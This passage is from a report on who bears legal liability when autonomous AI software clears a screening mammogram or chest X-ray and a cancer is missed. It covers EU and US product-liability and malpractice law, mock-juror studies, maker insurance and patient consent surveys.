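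The programme chose to leave mammograms unread by radiologists, and it saves their reading time. It also controls the exclusion list, the monitoring and often the threshold. It could argue that it relied on a certified product whose inner workings it cannot inspect. That defence is fair if the model had a hidden fault, but not if the programme skipped the silent trial or ignored a machine upgrade.

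The radiologist who oversees the system should answer only for what she controls, such as whether the software keeps clearing examinations after the warning limits have been passed. Some hospitals may want to name her as the responsible person because she is licensed and insured and can switch the software off. But she could not have seen this woman's tumour on any dashboard, and few radiologists would accept the role if it made them liable for thousands of images they never saw.

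The best arrangement is for the programme to compensate the woman and then recover the money from the maker if the software was at fault. She would not have to work out which of them had failed. The contract could divide the cost like this:

| What the investigation finds | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|
| No sign of cancer on the mammogram | Neither, because readers would have missed it too |
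| A clear sign, with the software set up as instructed | The maker |
| An update to the AI lowered the score | The maker |
| A machine upgrade lowered the score and nobody checked | The programme, and also the maker if it gave no warning about upgrades |
| She had reported a lump, so a radiologist should have read the examination | The programme |

Responsibility is harder to assign when the missed tumour was faint. In AITIC, the Spanish trial, most of the cancers that the software cleared were ones that only one of the two radiologists had noticed. Where a panel settles such disagreements, it might have dismissed the finding, so the programme could argue that not having a radiologist read the image made no difference.

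### Claiming against the maker in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. A patient suing over a missed finding would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Proving a defect will probably be the hardest part of her claim. The maker can argue that nobody is entitled to expect software that never misses a cancer. She can answer that a woman invited for screening is entitled to expect roughly the protection two radiologists would have given her, especially if nobody told her they would not be reading her mammogram.

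Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how other products could foreseeably affect the software. That could include the effect of an upgrade to a mammography machine, such as the one that raised Mia's scores in Scotland. Courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to prevent it. A maker might reply that the purpose of rule-out software is to save reading time.

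A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators may help her. It held that patients can expect particularly high safety from such devices, and that if a group of devices has a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective without proof that it failed. Copies of the same software version are identical, so evidence that the software misses a certain type of tumour at other hospitals could support her claim.

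She is unlikely to have that evidence, so the directive lets her ask the court for it. She must first present facts that make her claim plausible, and an independent radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible might be enough. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists technical documentation, testing materials and monitoring data as examples of such evidence under the German draft law. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective.

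The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Makers also lose some familiar defences under the directive. A maker cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so instructions that make a healthcare professional responsible would not defeat that person's claim. A maker cannot reduce its liability by showing that the hospital also made a mistake. It also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if its own update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, caused the defect. It can still escape liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though countries may remove this defence.

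A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. Choosing a threshold within the range the maker allows should not count as a substantial modification. Choosing one outside that range might, if it adds a risk the maker had not assessed.

A patient has three years to start a claim from when she knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Programmes should therefore keep their records for 25 years.

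### Whether the new rules cover her mammogram

The new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use on or after 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* added products launched on that day, which the original text had left out.

Vara and ChestLink were both on sale before then. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, though lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software at all. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. If the maker retrained its model in late December 2026, the woman's claim could depend on whether the old or new model cleared her mammogram, and whether a court considers the retraining substantial.

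It also depends on where she lives, because each country must put the directive into its own law. Germany published its act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence, so a woman suing only the maker might be able to get the hospital's monitoring records. But a third party's refusal does not let the court presume a defect, because the maker is not to blame for it.

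Many countries look likely to miss the deadline. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, so it omits the German act. It lists 12 more countries as having started, including Lithuania, where Oxipit is based, and 13 as having made no significant progress, including France and Spain. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline. In a country that is late, the woman generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company.

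National laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, so claimants there would need to show only that the defect is difficult to prove.

### Claiming against the hospital

In most countries, a claim against a hospital or radiologist requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a fault had caused the harm. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. Fault therefore remains a matter for national law.

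The woman may therefore find it easier to sue the maker, even if the programme's mistake contributed more to the harm. To succeed against the programme, she would need to show that a competent programme would have acted differently. This is easiest to show where national guidelines require two readers and the programme ignored them. A programme that followed a published protocol, tested the software locally and acted on every alarm would have a good defence. She could then lose against both the maker and the programme, even though her cancer was visible.

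In Great Britain, product liability still follows the 1985 model. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 proposing to treat software and AI as products. It closes in January 2027, and a final report should follow late that year. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU's new rules, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September 2026.

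### Malpractice and product claims in the United States

The woman's case could not legally happen in the United States, where a physician has to interpret every mammogram. A chest X-ray cleared by AI without a radiologist is the more likely test case there, if the FDA ever authorises such a system.

State law mainly governs malpractice. The patient must usually show that a doctor or hospital fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Imaging Technology News suggests that once an AI device is part of the standard of care, a doctor who follows it may avoid liability when it is wrong, while one who ignores it may be liable for the resulting harm. That rule could not apply to a radiologist who never saw the film, so the patient would have to argue that the hospital was negligent in buying, configuring or monitoring the software.

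A claim against the maker faces different obstacles. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims against devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, but generally not claims against those cleared through 510(k). The first autonomous chest X-ray product would probably use the newer De Novo route, and it is less settled whether federal law blocks claims against devices authorized that way.

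Makers of medical products often rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets them meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. The doctrine assumes that a doctor weighs those warnings for each patient. This defence looks weaker if the software's report goes out before any doctor has seen the image.

### What mock jurors think of radiologists and AI

Jurors can influence American malpractice cases, even those that settle, because both sides try to predict how a jury would react. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a written case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The team varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The results below come from AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

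| Share who held the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of participants who held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed that the AI had found fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that radiologists could be worse off legally if they miss something the AI found than if they miss it without AI.

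This matters for the examinations that rule-out software sends to radiologists. In the example of 100,000 women, the software sent on 40,000 examinations, of which 611 contained a detectable cancer. If a radiologist missed one of the 611, a lawyer might claim that the software had "flagged" it. The defence should explain that more than 98% of the examinations sent on had no detectable cancer.

A second experiment, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups. Both read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the case described one review of the scan, compared with 53% when it described two. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second look would also reduce blame when the AI misses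 the abnormality.

Neither experiment tested a case in which no radiologist read the image. In the closest case, both the AI and the radiologist missed the disease, and at least half of participants still blamed the radiologist, who had looked at the scan. The results do not show whether jurors would blame a hospital that had arranged for nobody to look, or how they would divide the blame between the hospital and the AI's maker. The second experiment suggests that people give credit for care, which might count against the hospital. Participants also answered alone after reading a short case, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. In most of Europe, judges would decide instead.

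### A maker that insured itself

One maker of autonomous diagnostic software has already taken on some of this risk. Imaging Technology News reports that IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients. Its eye-screening software, IDx-DR, works without a specialist. The American Medical Association's policy expects developers of autonomous AI to accept liability for misdiagnosis, carry insurance and include this in their agreements with users. Digital Diagnostics welcomes the approach in *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*.

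Insurance does not by itself entitle a patient or hospital to payment. A hospital needs to know how much the policy covers, which cases it excludes, and whether the maker will pay the hospital's legal costs. An exclusion for poor images or locally chosen thresholds could remove much of the protection. The hospital should also check that cover continues after the contract ends, because a cancer missed in the contract's last month may not appear until years later.

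Digital Diagnostics also took on a narrower risk than a chest X-ray company would. Its software looks for one eye disease in people with diabetes, who should be retested regularly. A normal chest X-ray report implies that dozens of diseases are absent. Mammography is closer to the eye test because it looks for one disease, but a missed cancer can lead to a much larger claim. If a maker won't accept any liability for examinations its software clears alone, hospitals should take that as a warning that the maker may not trust its own miss rate.

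### What patients would accept

The most quoted British figures on public opinion are 80% support for AI in radiology and 5% for autonomous AI. Nash and colleagues attribute them to a Royal College of Radiologists survey but cite a 2023 American journal article on patients' perspectives. The figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025), which reports a December 2024 online poll of 1,021 adults in Great Britain, drawn from the general public rather than from patients.

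Both figures seem to come from one question, which asked people to pick the view closest to their own:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, but a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| AI works independently, without a radiologist's input | 5% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The first three answers add up to 80%, which includes the 5%. The poll did not offer rule-out as an option, so it is unclear whether people who want a doctor involved in difficult cases would let software clear the simplest ones. The 5% counts only people who preferred full autonomy, and others may be willing to tolerate it. In another question, nearly half thought AI could already analyse scans in real time instead of a radiologist, so many people seem to want a doctor involved even if they believe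 the software could do the work.

Morton's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* describes a survey of 1,041 people attending a Dublin hospital's radiology department. Most would not agree to AI as the only reader of their images, even if it were quicker, more efficient and more accurate. This is strong evidence against expecting better accuracy figures to win patients over.

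Briody, Singh and colleagues, in *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, found that 96% of patients surveyed at one centre wanted to be told if AI was used to interpret their images. Of the respondents, 53.4% preferred to give consent in writing and 33.6% verbally. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

A programme should tell women before the appointment that software may be the only reader, and let them choose a human reader without losing their place. Nash and colleagues also want patients to know who is responsible for their diagnosis and how to get a radiologist's opinion. If software could clear 60% of examinations but half of the women opted out, it would clear only about 30%. Fewer women might opt out than surveys suggest, because many people accept the default, but a programme should not rely on an opt-out that women are unlikely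 to notice.

It should also record who opts out. Basak Dogan, who led an American survey on AI reading of screening mammograms, told RSNA that trust in AI varies with education, racial background and earlier medical experiences. If opting out follows the same pattern, software could be the only reader much more often for some groups of women than for others, and the cancers it misses could be concentrated in those groups.
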